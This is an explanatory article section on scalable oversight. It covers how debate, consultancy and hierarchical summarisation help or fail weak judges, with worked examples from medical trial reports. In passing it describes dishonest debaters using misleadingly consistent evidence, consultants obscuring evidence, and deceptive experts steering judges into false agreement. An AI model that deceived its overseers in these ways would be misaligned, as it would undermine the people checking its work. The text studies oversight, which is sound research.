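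Verdicts can also agree when they shouldn't. Suppose the treatment reports are grouped by content. They would probably split into one cluster about patients on general wards and another about patients in intensive care, because the two kinds of report use different vocabulary.

| Cluster | Treated patients who recovered | Untreated patients who recovered |
|---|---|---|
| General wards | 90 of 100 (90%) | 765 of 900 (85%) |
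| Intensive care | 360 of 900 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Both together | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 795 of 1,000 (79.5%) |

Treated patients recovered more often than untreated patients in both clusters, by 5 and 10 percentage points, but much less often overall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises here because nine in ten treated patients were in intensive care, where recovery was less common with or without the treatment.

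The correct conclusion depends on why most of the treated patients were in intensive care. If doctors gave the treatment mainly to patients who were already there, the totals are misleading and the comparisons within each cluster are right. If the treated and untreated groups had each been split equally between the two settings, the recovery rates would be 65 percent with the treatment and 57.5 percent without it. But if all 2,000 patients began on general wards, chance decided who received the treatment, and its side effects sent most of the treated patients to intensive care, then the totals are right and the treatment is harmful. It would still be true in both clusters that treated patients did better than untreated patients in the same setting.

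If each node passes up only "yes, by 5 points" or "yes, by 10 points", this error is hidden because the next node receives two verdicts that agree. To prevent it, each node would have to pass up four numbers: how many treated and untreated patients there were, and how many in each group recovered. These numbers would show the reversal, but deciding which comparison to trust also requires knowing how patients came to receive the treatment and whether the feature that defines the cluster, here the type of ward, was fixed before treatment began.

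### Separating the causes of failure

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example of the same problem. The task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list divided among several models. If each model returns only the second-smallest number in its part, the right answer may be lost. Each has to return its two smallest numbers, and another model can then find the answer among them. In the experiments, a planning model rewrote the instructions to ask for the two smallest numbers.

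Xu and colleagues split the performance of such a system into three factors:

ρ_system = ρ_task × ρ_merge × ρ_model

Each factor is at most 1. ρ_task is the share of the full score that the best available merging step could achieve from perfect notes on every chunk, written in the required format and length. It falls below 1 when chunks depend on one another in ways the notes do not capture. ρ_merge is the share of that score that remains when the actual merging step uses the same perfect notes, and ρ_model is the share that then remains when the notes come from real models that make mistakes. If each factor is 0.9, the system keeps about 73 percent of the possible score.

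The experiments covered six tasks at lengths of up to 128,000 tokens. In one task, models had to find the *k*th largest or smallest number in a list. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B scored 9 percent when it read the list in one pass and 57 percent when the list was split into chunks of 16,000 tokens. The stronger GPT-4o scored 33 percent in one pass. Chunking helped because the main problem in this task was that models lost track of long inputs. In another task, a model had to identify a speaker whose name was missing from a long script. Llama scored 18 percent in one pass, 17 percent with chunks of 64,000 tokens and 4 percent with chunks of 1,000. The clues lay in how the characters spoke to one another across the script, so smaller chunks lost them. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens made no difference to that task.

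Xu and colleagues could not measure the factors directly on these tasks, so they inferred which one dominated from how the scores changed with chunk size. The models date from 2024, and later ones handle long inputs better. That raises ρ_model but does little for ρ_task, which is already defined with perfect notes. In the treatment tree, a stronger AI in every node would not solve the ward example unless the nodes also passed up different information or the designer divided the reports differently.

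The best chunk size also varied by task, so a designer has to find it by trial. Xu and colleagues tried this on question-answering and summarisation tasks, and testing each size on five documents was enough to find one that scored at or near the best.

### When many items interact at once

Asking every node for patient counts works because the designer knows in advance which details will matter elsewhere. A discussion that began with Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) concerns bodies of information where no one may know this. Christiano wanted an AI to make predictions from human beliefs, updated on more data than any human could read. The proposal was to search for a set of background claims, *Z*, that a human finds plausible and that also predicts the data well. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reads this as choosing the *Z* that maximises

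log P(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z),

where P(Z) is the human's estimate, before seeing the data, that everything in *Z* is true, and each (xᵢ, yᵢ) is one question and its known answer.

The sum on the right is easy to divide. To predict one answer, a human may need only a few relevant claims, even if *Z* is as large as a library. P(Z) is much harder to divide, because it depends on how the claims are related, which a human can't learn by judging each claim separately. Suppose *Z* contains 1,000 claims, each 99 percent likely to be true. The chance that all are true is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, if the claims are independent, but 99 percent if they are either all true or all false.

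The natural remedy is to group related claims and treat the groups as independent. Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger discussed why this may fail in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022). In an example of Irving's that the *Notes* describe, a language model moves in tiny steps from a sentence about huskies to a sentence about ripe tomatoes. Neighboring sentences are closely related, although the first and last are unrelated. Any boundary therefore separates sentences that depend on each other. Medical trials can vary just as gradually, in dose or in the age of the patients. A boundary at 50 milligrams puts trials of 49 and 51 milligrams in different clusters.

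Irving also considered whether a human could judge small combinations of claims, such as every pair, and calculate the rest. The *Notes* use a four-sided die to show that this can fail too. Suppose the three claims are that the die shows "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3". Any two of them are true together with probability 1/4, but all three can never be true together. If the claims are instead "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4", any two are still true together with probability 1/4, but so are all three.

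The same thing can happen with reports. Suppose one report traces a contamination to drug batch 1 or 2, another to batch 1 or 3, and a third to batch 2 or 3. Any two of these reports are consistent and together identify a single batch, so a cluster with only two of them would return a confident verdict. Only a node that receives all three would reveal that at least one report must be wrong.

In a debate, a dishonest debater could cite such pairs as proof that all the evidence is consistent. Shah suggested finding a way to block arguments from small combinations when debaters know that those arguments do not apply. The *Notes* add that it would also be enough if every such argument had a reasonably simple counterargument, but no one has shown that this is the case. In reply to the *Notes*, Irving doubted that humans could understand this kind of statistical information without some simplifying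 assumption. One hope was that the errors from such an assumption would be smaller than the available safety margins.

### What similar clusters hide

Suppose that 30 laboratory studies used the faulty blood-test kit and favour the treatment, while 30 hospital trials used other tests and found no benefit. If reports are grouped by study method, the laboratory reports fill three clusters. Debaters in those clusters can see that all the results depend on one kit, and the node can treat them as little more than a single finding. If reports are assigned at random, most of the 30 end up in clusters with few or no other laboratory reports, and nobody is likely to notice that they used the same kit.

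But the clusters that reveal the shared kit also hide the disagreement. The laboratory clusters contain only evidence in favour and the hospital clusters only evidence against. The two are compared only at a higher level, as short verdicts that may not mention blood tests. A mixed cluster would have put a laboratory study beside a hospital trial, so a debater could have traced their disagreement to the kit.

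A designer could get both kinds of cluster by building two trees over the same reports, one grouped by method and one at random. This doubles the work from 111 rounds to 222, but if the two conclusions differ, the judge learns that the division itself affects the answer. None of the four systems does this. RAPTOR's overlapping groups are a compromise that takes less work, since they let one passage sit beside several kinds of neighbour. However, a report that joins three clusters can reach the top three times, and a higher node would have to detect that it is the same report.

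## How reliable the judgement of one cluster is

In the treatment tree, 100 of the 111 rounds take place at the bottom level, and every later round works from their results. In published experiments, judges who have followed a debate pick the right one of two answers between about 50 and more than 95 percent of the time. The highest figures come from judges who mostly knew the answer beforehand, so they are weak evidence of how well debate works. A better measure is how much more often judges are right with a debate than without one.

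### What debate has to beat

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer and the judge can question it. In the original version of consultancy, experimenters assign the AI the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusts the AI is then right only half the time, which makes consultancy fairly easy to beat. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three sets of experiments, with human and AI judges, in which debate beat consultancy.

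The earliest of the three, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), had people judge debates about a text that only the debaters could read. When judges instead heard from a single consultant, many of their errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judges, but used language models as debaters. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, whereas a stronger consultant made them less accurate because they agreed with it more often.

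*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models as judges. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. The health official has not read the 1,000 reports, so a debater can help simply by quoting one. An AI that judges a bottom-level cluster has usually read all ten reports, so debate has to improve its reasoning rather than supply missing facts.

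A plain assessment of a cluster is closer to open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues found no consistent overall advantage for debate over open consultancy. Debate helped when the AI's preferred answer was wrong but hurt when it was right. Suppose debate corrects three in ten wrong assessments and makes one in twenty right ones wrong. If plain assessment gets 70 of the 100 clusters right, debate corrects nine and makes three or four wrong. If plain assessment gets 90 right, debate corrects three and makes four or five wrong, so the tree would do better without debate.

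### People and AI systems as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded what judges believed before and after a debate. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. About half of the 507 participants began with a false belief about their topic. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely concerned exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

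Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, but the change was not statistically significant. The debate group happened to start well below 50 percent, which left more room for improvement, and the two groups finished only nine points apart. If the verdicts at the bottom of a tree were right 57.6 percent of the time, the tree would be a poor guide to the treatment.

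Confidence helped to identify the better verdicts. In a larger pool of judges, accuracy was 61.3 percent overall and 74.0 percent among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A tree could therefore hold another round wherever the judge is unsure. Voting also helped. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy was 45.8 percent before debate and 65.3 percent after. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before they talked and 62.2 percent afterwards.

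AI judges gained much less:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The contrast between people and AI is less sharp than the title suggests, because a judge who already knows nine answers in ten has few errors to correct. To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold true or false beliefs about each topic. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3 to 60.1 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent when it was instructed to hold a false belief. A model told what to believe may be following its instructions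 instead of weighing the arguments, so these results are hard to apply to a judge that is honestly mistaken.

Panels of AI judges did better when their members were different models. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, while the accuracy of panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent. In panels of three copies, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8 percent of the time, compared with 17.7 percent for a judge who alone had the wrong answer. If several AI systems judge the same cluster, it is probably safer to collect their votes before they see one another's reasons.

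### Whether the judge checks the objection

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) compared debate with open consultancy, the more demanding baseline. One model wrote an answer to a programming or logic problem and defended it. In the debate condition, a second copy of the model assessed whether the answer was right and argued for its own conclusion. A weaker judge, which was given the problem and the answer, then gave a verdict.

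Debate improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of debater and judge, by 14 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. In the other two it made almost no difference. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. One of the three gains shrank when the judge had a simpler prompt, but it remained significant.

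Success depended on the critic being better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on the judge checking what the critic said. One problem asked for a tree (a set of points joined by branches) in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number. The proposed program accepted some impossible requests. The critic pointed out that the sum for *n* points is at least 2*n* − 1, so three points can never give a sum of 3. The judge worked through that case, found that the minimum was 5, and rejected a program it had accepted without the critic.

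In one pairing where debate failed, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong answer for *n* = 0. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special case for zero, which the program did not have, and dismissed the objection. Among correct verdicts in this pairing, judges had done their own checking in 82 percent of those reached without a critic and 31 percent of those reached with one. With a critic, they had begun to summarise the argument instead of checking it.

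A judge can check some objections to medical evidence. For example, if a critic says that a trial left 40 patients out of its results, the judge can compare two tables in the report. But there may be nothing to calculate when the objection is that the patients were unlike those the health service treats. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic because a program could confirm the right answers, and they do not claim that their results carry over to questions without clear answers.

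Longer debates did not help. When the judge saw only the proposed answer and the critic's first message, 94 to 99 percent of the verdicts in the successful pairings stayed the same. A bottom-level round could therefore consist of one assessment, one criticism and one verdict, although the critic and the judge would still have to read the ten reports. The experiment used models without further training, so rebuttals may still be useful when developers train models through debate.

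### Letting the experts change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the contest with a search for agreement. Two AI experts first answer a difficult question separately. They then look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, either expert may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then reads the discussion and decides.

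Jiang and colleagues used 620 graduate-level and expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two experts was initially right. Averaged over all conditions, the judges' accuracy was:

| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two separate arguments, no interaction | 57.0% |
| Search for the crux | 62.1% |
| The better expert's first answer, no judge | 64.6% |

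One of the two experts was always right, so a coin toss between their answers would have been correct half the time. Debate did no better than that, and did worse than showing the judge two separate arguments. The search for the crux did better than both, but the judge contributed very little. The experts ended in agreement on at least 96 percent of questions, and in the cases that Jiang and colleagues tallied, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The 62.1 percent therefore mainly measures how often two experts persuaded each other of the truth. Always trusting the better expert would have been slightly more accurate, but would have required knowing which expert was better.

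This result need not contradict Elasky and colleagues', because the two experiments tested different kinds of debate. Jiang's debaters had to defend their first answers to the end, even if they came to see that they were wrong, while Elasky's critic could agree with the proposed answer. The judges also differed. Jiang and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which were much too weak to check arguments about graduate-level science. With stronger judges, debate beat the search for the crux by about three points.

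*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also found that, on a set of factual questions, more capable judges reached better verdicts, but more capable debaters did not win more often. The questions were equally difficult for all judges, though, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason honestly. If one expert talks the other into a false answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge will almost certainly accept that answer. A judge who worries that the AI might be deceptive needs an opponent with a reason to keep disagreeing. For routine clusters, where the main concern is honest misreading, two assessors who can concede a point may work better.

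### A judge who has already heard the answer

The judges in the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues began with no strong opinion. A judge in an evidence hierarchy often starts with one, because the system has stored a verdict and the judge knows the AI is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people in this position. They told participants a model was usually but not always right, and made sure it was right on three out of four questions.

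In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. After questioning the model, they were right 71 percent of the time, less often than if they had always accepted its first answer. The half who had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers were right 73 percent of the time, and the others 69 percent. The planned tests found no overall benefit from the two-sided arguments, but a later analysis found that people who had read them did better on the questions the model got wrong. Kenton and colleagues had found the same pattern with AI judges.

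The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4 and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. The lists did not improve accuracy, which was 73 percent with them and 74 percent without. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. A later group, who could earn $15 for each correct answer, did the same. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the model's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

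Another ten people did the research without seeing an AI answer. They averaged 73 percent, about the same as the others, but two of them scored 87.5 and 89.6 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen an AI answer. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer lowered the others' scores.

In the 2026 version of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues limit their negative results to the simple methods they tried, which did not include multi-turn debate. In 2025, they wrote that they knew of no published test in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a leading model. Elasky and colleagues have since found such an advantage, but with AI judges. Carro and colleagues used human judges but compared debate with the weaker form of consultancy.

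A system that stores verdicts could at least hide them at first. The official would hear both sides of a dispute about a cluster and write down a judgement before learning which side the AI took. This is harder at the top of the tree, where the official has probably read the synthesis already.

### Rounds held over documents

Most of these experiments use questions with a single correct answer, but ten reports can disagree for reasons that call for different responses. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) presents RAMDocs, a test collection that includes several of these reasons. Some documents disagree because the question is ambiguous, so a good answer has to include more than one possibility. Others contain misinformation or irrelevant material, which a good answer leaves out. In the treatment example, two trials might disagree because they tested different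 doses or because one misreported its results, and a majority vote would treat both cases alike.

The same paper introduces MADAM-RAG, which gives every document its own agent. The agents debate, and a separate model, the aggregator, combines the discussion into an answer. In a cluster of ten reports, each agent would say what its own report implies and respond to the other nine, so a single dissenting trial would have an agent presenting its findings. The method improved results on RAMDocs and on standard tests, and worked best when the documents conflicted strongly. The aggregator was an important part of the system, so a cluster would still need a good judge even if every report had its own agent. MADAM-RAG was also designed to produce better answers, not a transcript that a weaker judge could check.

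*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) uses debate to examine one scientific paper at a time and find weaknesses that its authors did not admit. Five AI skeptics look for problems of scope, method, theory, reproducibility and fairness. Each works in a separate tree, and every node in that tree is a short debate:

1. The skeptic names a weakness and quotes the paper in support.
2. An advocate for the paper replies.
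3. The skeptic revises the criticism or withdraws it.
4. A moderator decides whether the criticism is valid and whether to open new nodes for more specific versions of it.

A panel then reviews each surviving criticism from all five points of view. It can reject a criticism, lower its severity or move it to another category.

The researchers tested the debate system on 100 papers. For each one, they had a list of weaknesses that peer reviewers or later papers had pointed out and the authors had not acknowledged. The system's ten highest-ranked criticisms covered 36.1 percent of the listed weaknesses, and 40.3 percent of all its criticisms matched one. A single model that worked through the same five categories covered 32.6 percent, and 22.5 percent of its criticisms matched. Debate therefore found slightly more real problems, and a smaller share of its criticisms were doubtful, but it cost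 about $2.40 per paper instead of $0.08. For the 1,000 reports, the total would be $2,400 instead of $80.

The system stops after one level of more specific criticisms, because a second level did more harm than good:

| Levels of expansion | Panel review | Listed weaknesses covered | Criticisms that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 14.9% | 21.4% |
| 1 | No | 34.0% | 34.6% |
| 1 | Yes | 36.1% | 40.3% |
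| 2 | Yes | 37.4% | 22.1% |

At the second level, the agents split criticisms that were already specific into narrow or overlapping ones. The number of new branches rose from 5.2 to 14.8 per paper, while coverage rose by only 1.3 points. The scoring may account for some of the lost precision, because a very narrow criticism is less likely to match a broadly worded one on the list. The researchers classified 100 unmatched criticisms from the one-level system and considered 40 to be correct but more specific than the list. Another 27 were plausible and absent from the list, 20 repeated weaknesses that the authors had already admitted, and 13 were wrong. Even correct criticisms take time to read, though, and repeated ones don't help a judge who has little time.

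The panel changed 44 percent of the 908 criticisms it reviewed but rejected only 2. The researchers take the low number of rejections as a sign that the earlier debates had already removed the bad criticisms. Since 13 of the 100 unmatched criticisms were wrong, some errors evidently got past both the debates and the panel.

Only 61.6 percent of the system's quotations appeared word for word in the paper, compared with 78.2 percent of the single model's. The researchers attribute the difference to paraphrases that combine several passages, but an official who wants to look up a quotation needs the exact words. The models also received at most 12,000 characters of each paper, so a skeptic could have reported a detail as missing when it was in the part the skeptic was not given.

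### Judging one step without seeing the rest

Most of the debates above were free-form, meaning that the debaters could argue as they liked. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies that format. A tree imposes a stricter form, in which a judge at a higher node may see only ten verdicts and must decide whether they support the conclusion.

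Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested this directly in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for instance that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert defended the claim, even if it was false, with several subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. A second expert chose quotations that undermined the argument.

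Each judge saw only part of the argument, and none saw the review. Some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false. People who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance. After the experiment, Ought looked for the scoring rules that accepted the most true claims and few false ones. With these rules, accuracy was 55 percent for bare claims, 65 percent for claims with quotations, and 69 percent for claims with subclaims and quotations. With subclaims and quotations, the method rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but also 14 of the 24 true ones.

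These results depend on rules that Ought chose after seeing the data, and three other settings for the full arguments gave accuracies between 55 and 67 percent. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and the experiment could not establish whether adding subclaims made any difference. At most, the experiment shows that people who see one step can catch some bad arguments.

Under one scoring rule, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges had failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. Dividing the argument was also meant to make the steps simple, but many were still complicated.

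Other errors came from quotations that were misleading out of context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, as a reader of the whole review could tell from details such as one character's college degree. In cases like this, a quotation could make a claim seem more than 60 percent likely when the full text made it less than 10 percent likely. The second expert could answer only with short quotations, and often no short quotation could correct the impression.

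True claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer may never say that a film is good but spend a paragraph describing scenes that show it is. No single sentence from that paragraph would convince a judge. A dozen small inconsistencies in a trial report can also give a clear impression of careless work, though none would count for much on its own in a node verdict. Ought proposed larger trees for such cases and suggested letting critics object in their own words as well as in quotations, but had tested neither idea.

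## What is lost when results are passed upward

Ten reports of 10,000 tokens each total 100,000 tokens, while a node verdict in the treatment tree is about 300 tokens. Even after a perfect round, the verdict has to leave out nearly all the material considered. The form of the verdict determines how much the next level can still work out. It may be a yes or no, a probability, a summary, a summary with quotations, or the full record of the round.

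### Five kinds of verdict

Suppose nine of the ten trials in one cluster find that the treatment shortens the illness by about a day. The tenth trial enrolled only patients over 75, and 12 of its 200 treated patients had strokes, compared with 3 of 200 untreated ones. No report in any other cluster mentions strokes. The table shows what happens to the stroke finding at each of two levels.

| Format | The cluster passes up | The second-level node passes up | What the final node cannot recover |
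|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Yes" | "Yes" | That any trial found harm |
| Probability that the treatment works | 0.75 | 0.84 | Why the number is slightly low |
| Summary | Small benefit in nine trials, strokes in older patients in one | Small benefit in most trials, isolated safety concerns | Which harm, in which patients, and how often |
| Summary with quotations | The same, plus the sentence with the stroke figures | The sentence, if the node selects it | The text around the sentence, and anything nobody quoted |
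| Full record | Ten reports and one debate | 100 reports and eleven debates | Nothing, but it has to read everything |

A unanimous cluster would also have sent a yes, so the second-level node has no sign of a conflict. If one trial in each of the 100 clusters found strokes, the final node would still receive ten yeses, and all 100 reports of harm would be hidden from it.

A probability preserves a trace of the finding. Suppose the strokes lower this cluster's figure from 0.85 to 0.75, every other cluster sends 0.85, and each node takes an average. The second-level node then sends 0.84, and the final figure is 0.849. A reader who sees 0.84 cannot tell whether one cluster found strokes or all ten had slightly weaker trials. A separate probability of serious harm would help, provided the designer asked for one and did not average it in the same way.

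A summary can mention the harm, but the space for it shrinks at each level. A 300-token verdict has about 30 tokens for each report at the first level, 3 at the second and 0.3 at the top. The second-level node receives ten summaries, only one of which mentions strokes, and could reasonably condense them to "isolated safety concerns". A reader at the top could not tell whether that phrase refers to strokes or headaches.

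Passing results upward as quotations either preserves a figure exactly or loses it. If ten clusters each send three quotations, the second-level node receives 30 and may have room for only three. Quotations can also mislead without the text around them, as they did in Ought's experiment with film reviews.

Passing up the full record loses nothing, but the second-level node then receives a million tokens and the final node ten million, so the hierarchy saves no reading. To reduce the reading, each node can send a short verdict with links to its sources, and higher nodes can open the record underneath, much as a recursive language model can return to results it has stored. But a verdict of "yes" gives a higher node no reason to open the record, so the verdict has to include a detail worth checking, such as "one trial found strokes in patients over 75".

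### Summaries of summaries

Researchers at OpenAI tried repeated summarising on whole books in 2021, using versions of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, describe the procedure:

1. Cut the book into passages of about 600 tokens, which gives roughly 200 passages for an average book.
2. Summarise each passage, with the summaries of earlier passages alongside for context.
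3. Join 10 to 13 of these summaries and summarise the result, which leaves about 20 texts.
4. Join up to eight of those at a time and summarise again, until one summary remains. This usually took two more rounds.

The model learned to imitate summaries that people wrote for single steps, and was then trained further on such steps with RLHF. Reading a whole book took a person more than 12 hours, so a whole-book example would have cost over 50 times as much as a single-step one.

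For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model earned a 6 for over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for over 15 percent, but on average its summaries were much worse than human-written ones. The model's book summaries also scored lower than its work on any individual step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulate at each level.

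The training did little to stop such errors because people judged each summary only against the text directly beneath it, so a summary that faithfully repeated a mistake from the level below counted as good. Wu and colleagues would have liked people to consult the original book, but the models' short contexts prevented this. The input summaries also got worse towards the top of the tree, and people agreed less about quality when the input was less coherent.

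Some mistakes came from splitting the book into parts. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues also describe small hints of love or resentment that run through a whole book, each too minor for a chapter summary even when together they form a major theme. Side effects can be lost in the same way. If 40 trials each record one extra stroke, every cluster's summary may omit the strokes because there are too few in that cluster to seem important.

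Two smaller tests show where information disappeared. In the first, a separate model answered questions about each book from the summaries. Its answers scored 21.0 on word overlap with the correct answers when it had the summaries from just below the top of the tree, and 18.5 when it had only the final summary. In the second, the researchers included a question at every step of the tree. They judged that 29 of 100 questions could be answered correctly from the result, compared with 10 when the steps produced ordinary summaries. This method requires a new pass through the entire tree for every question. A tree built to determine whether the treatment works may need a second pass before anyone can rely on it for questions about strokes.

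Newer models also drop details. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article through chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous version and an instruction to share the important parts. On average, 8.8 of the article's 26 facts survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to last, while percentages, quotations and hedges were lost quickly. Asking the model at the end to present the information to a human reader recovered almost nothing. In texts with several viewpoints, strong arguments survived and weaker but valid ones disappeared. People nevertheless rated the relayed texts as more credible than the originals.

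The treatment tree has three steps and the instruction encouraged cutting, so the 34 percent survival rate should not be taken as a forecast for an evidence hierarchy. The order of the losses is more worrying, because a judge weighing trials needs the percentages and hedges more than the names.

### Giving the source text back

A merging node can also receive claims that are false. In plain hierarchical merging, the model at each higher level sees only the summaries from the level below. If one of them contains an invented detail, the model may repeat it as fact or build on it. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried to reduce such errors by supplying original text at every merge. They chose that text in three ways:

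- Extract: a small model, trained for the purpose, picks out the most important sentences.
- Retrieve: the software uses each summary as a search query and takes the best-matching passages.
- Cite: the model cites numbered passages as it writes, and the software selects those it cites most.

The selected text then either replaces the summaries at the next merge (Replace) or accompanies them as evidence (Support).

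Ou and Lapata tested the six combinations on 151 collections of American court documents and 194 recent books, all longer than 100,000 tokens. The table gives the results for the larger of two Llama 3.1 models. "Source agreement" is an automatic score for how well a summary fits the original text. "Matched facts" compares the facts in a summary with those in an expert's summary, and it falls when the summary omits facts the expert included or contains facts the expert's summary lacks.

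| Method | Source agreement: court documents | Source agreement: books | Matched facts: court documents | Matched facts: books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass over shortened text | 77.6 | 57.9 | 41.5 | 35.2 |
| Plain merging | 76.3 | 57.8 | 48.2 | 42.2 |
| Extract, Replace | 79.9 | 59.7 | 42.7 | 23.5 |
| Extract, Support | 79.0 | 58.5 | 49.7 | 45.6 |
| Retrieve, Replace | 80.3 | 66.7 | 43.8 | 25.4 |
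| Retrieve, Support | 78.8 | 59.3 | 49.8 | 44.3 |
| Cite, Replace | 85.8 | 78.4 | 40.6 | 21.8 |
| Cite, Support | 83.9 | 57.0 | 46.8 | 40.8 |

Replacing the summaries with original text improved agreement with the source but cut the matched facts for books by nearly half. Each original passage covers only a single event, and the resulting summaries dwelt on casual dialogue and scene descriptions. Giving the smaller model four times as much text per merge helped, but it still scored below Support. Keeping the summaries and adding text chosen by Extract or Retrieve gave the best results on matched facts, although the gain over plain merging was only 1.5 to 3.4 points. This favours a summary with quotations over a verdict made of quotations alone.

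Ou and Lapata also checked the claims in several summaries of one novel by hand. With Extract and Support, 72.7 percent of the claims were correct, compared with 59.1 percent for plain merging and 48.8 percent for Extract and Replace. One novel is little evidence, and today's models would probably invent less than Llama 3.1. The scores cover only the final summaries, so they do not show at which level an error arose or whether it grew.

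Sarthi and colleagues found that invented content was much less of a problem in RAPTOR. They examined 150 summaries from its trees and found invented content in six, or 4 percent. One summary described two characters as sisters with no basis in the text. None of the inventions reappeared at a higher level, and they had no discernible effect on how well the system answered questions. At the same rate, four or five of the 111 verdicts in the treatment tree would contain something invented.

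The two results differ largely because the systems use summaries differently. RAPTOR can give the model original passages as well as summaries, and few questions depend on one invented detail. Plain merging builds its final text entirely from other summaries, and every claim in that text counts towards the score. Each RAPTOR summary also condenses about seven short passages, whereas each of Ou and Lapata's first summaries condenses 8,000 tokens. Six inventions are too few to show that inventions do not spread. Even if 40 percent of inventions spread, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none in a sample of six did.

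### Letting groups hear from one another

Clusters could also exchange results before they pass anything up. *GroupDebate* (2024) tests an exchange of this kind, using cooperative debate like that of Du and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. Divide the agents into groups at random, and have each agent answer the question alone.
2. Within each group, let the agents read one another's answers and revise their own.
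3. Summarise each group's answers and share the summaries with the other groups.
4. Have the groups debate internally again, and repeat the exchange for a fixed number of stages. A majority vote among all the agents settles the answer.

The purpose is to save tokens. Let *M* agents debate for *T* rounds about a question of *Q* tokens, with at most *C* tokens in each answer or summary. The cost of ordinary debate grows in proportion to

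MTQ + (M²T + MT²)C.

The M² appears because every agent has to take in the output of every other agent. With *N* groups and *S* stages, the cost becomes

MTQ + (M²T/N + MSN)C.

Adding groups reduces the reading within each group, which lowers M²T/N, but creates more group summaries to read, which raises MSN. The two balance when N = √(MT/S). With eight agents, four rounds and two stages, that gives four groups, and the expression in brackets falls from 384 to 128. These formulas describe growth and omit constant factors. The largest measured saving was 51.7 percent, in experiments with GPT-3.5.

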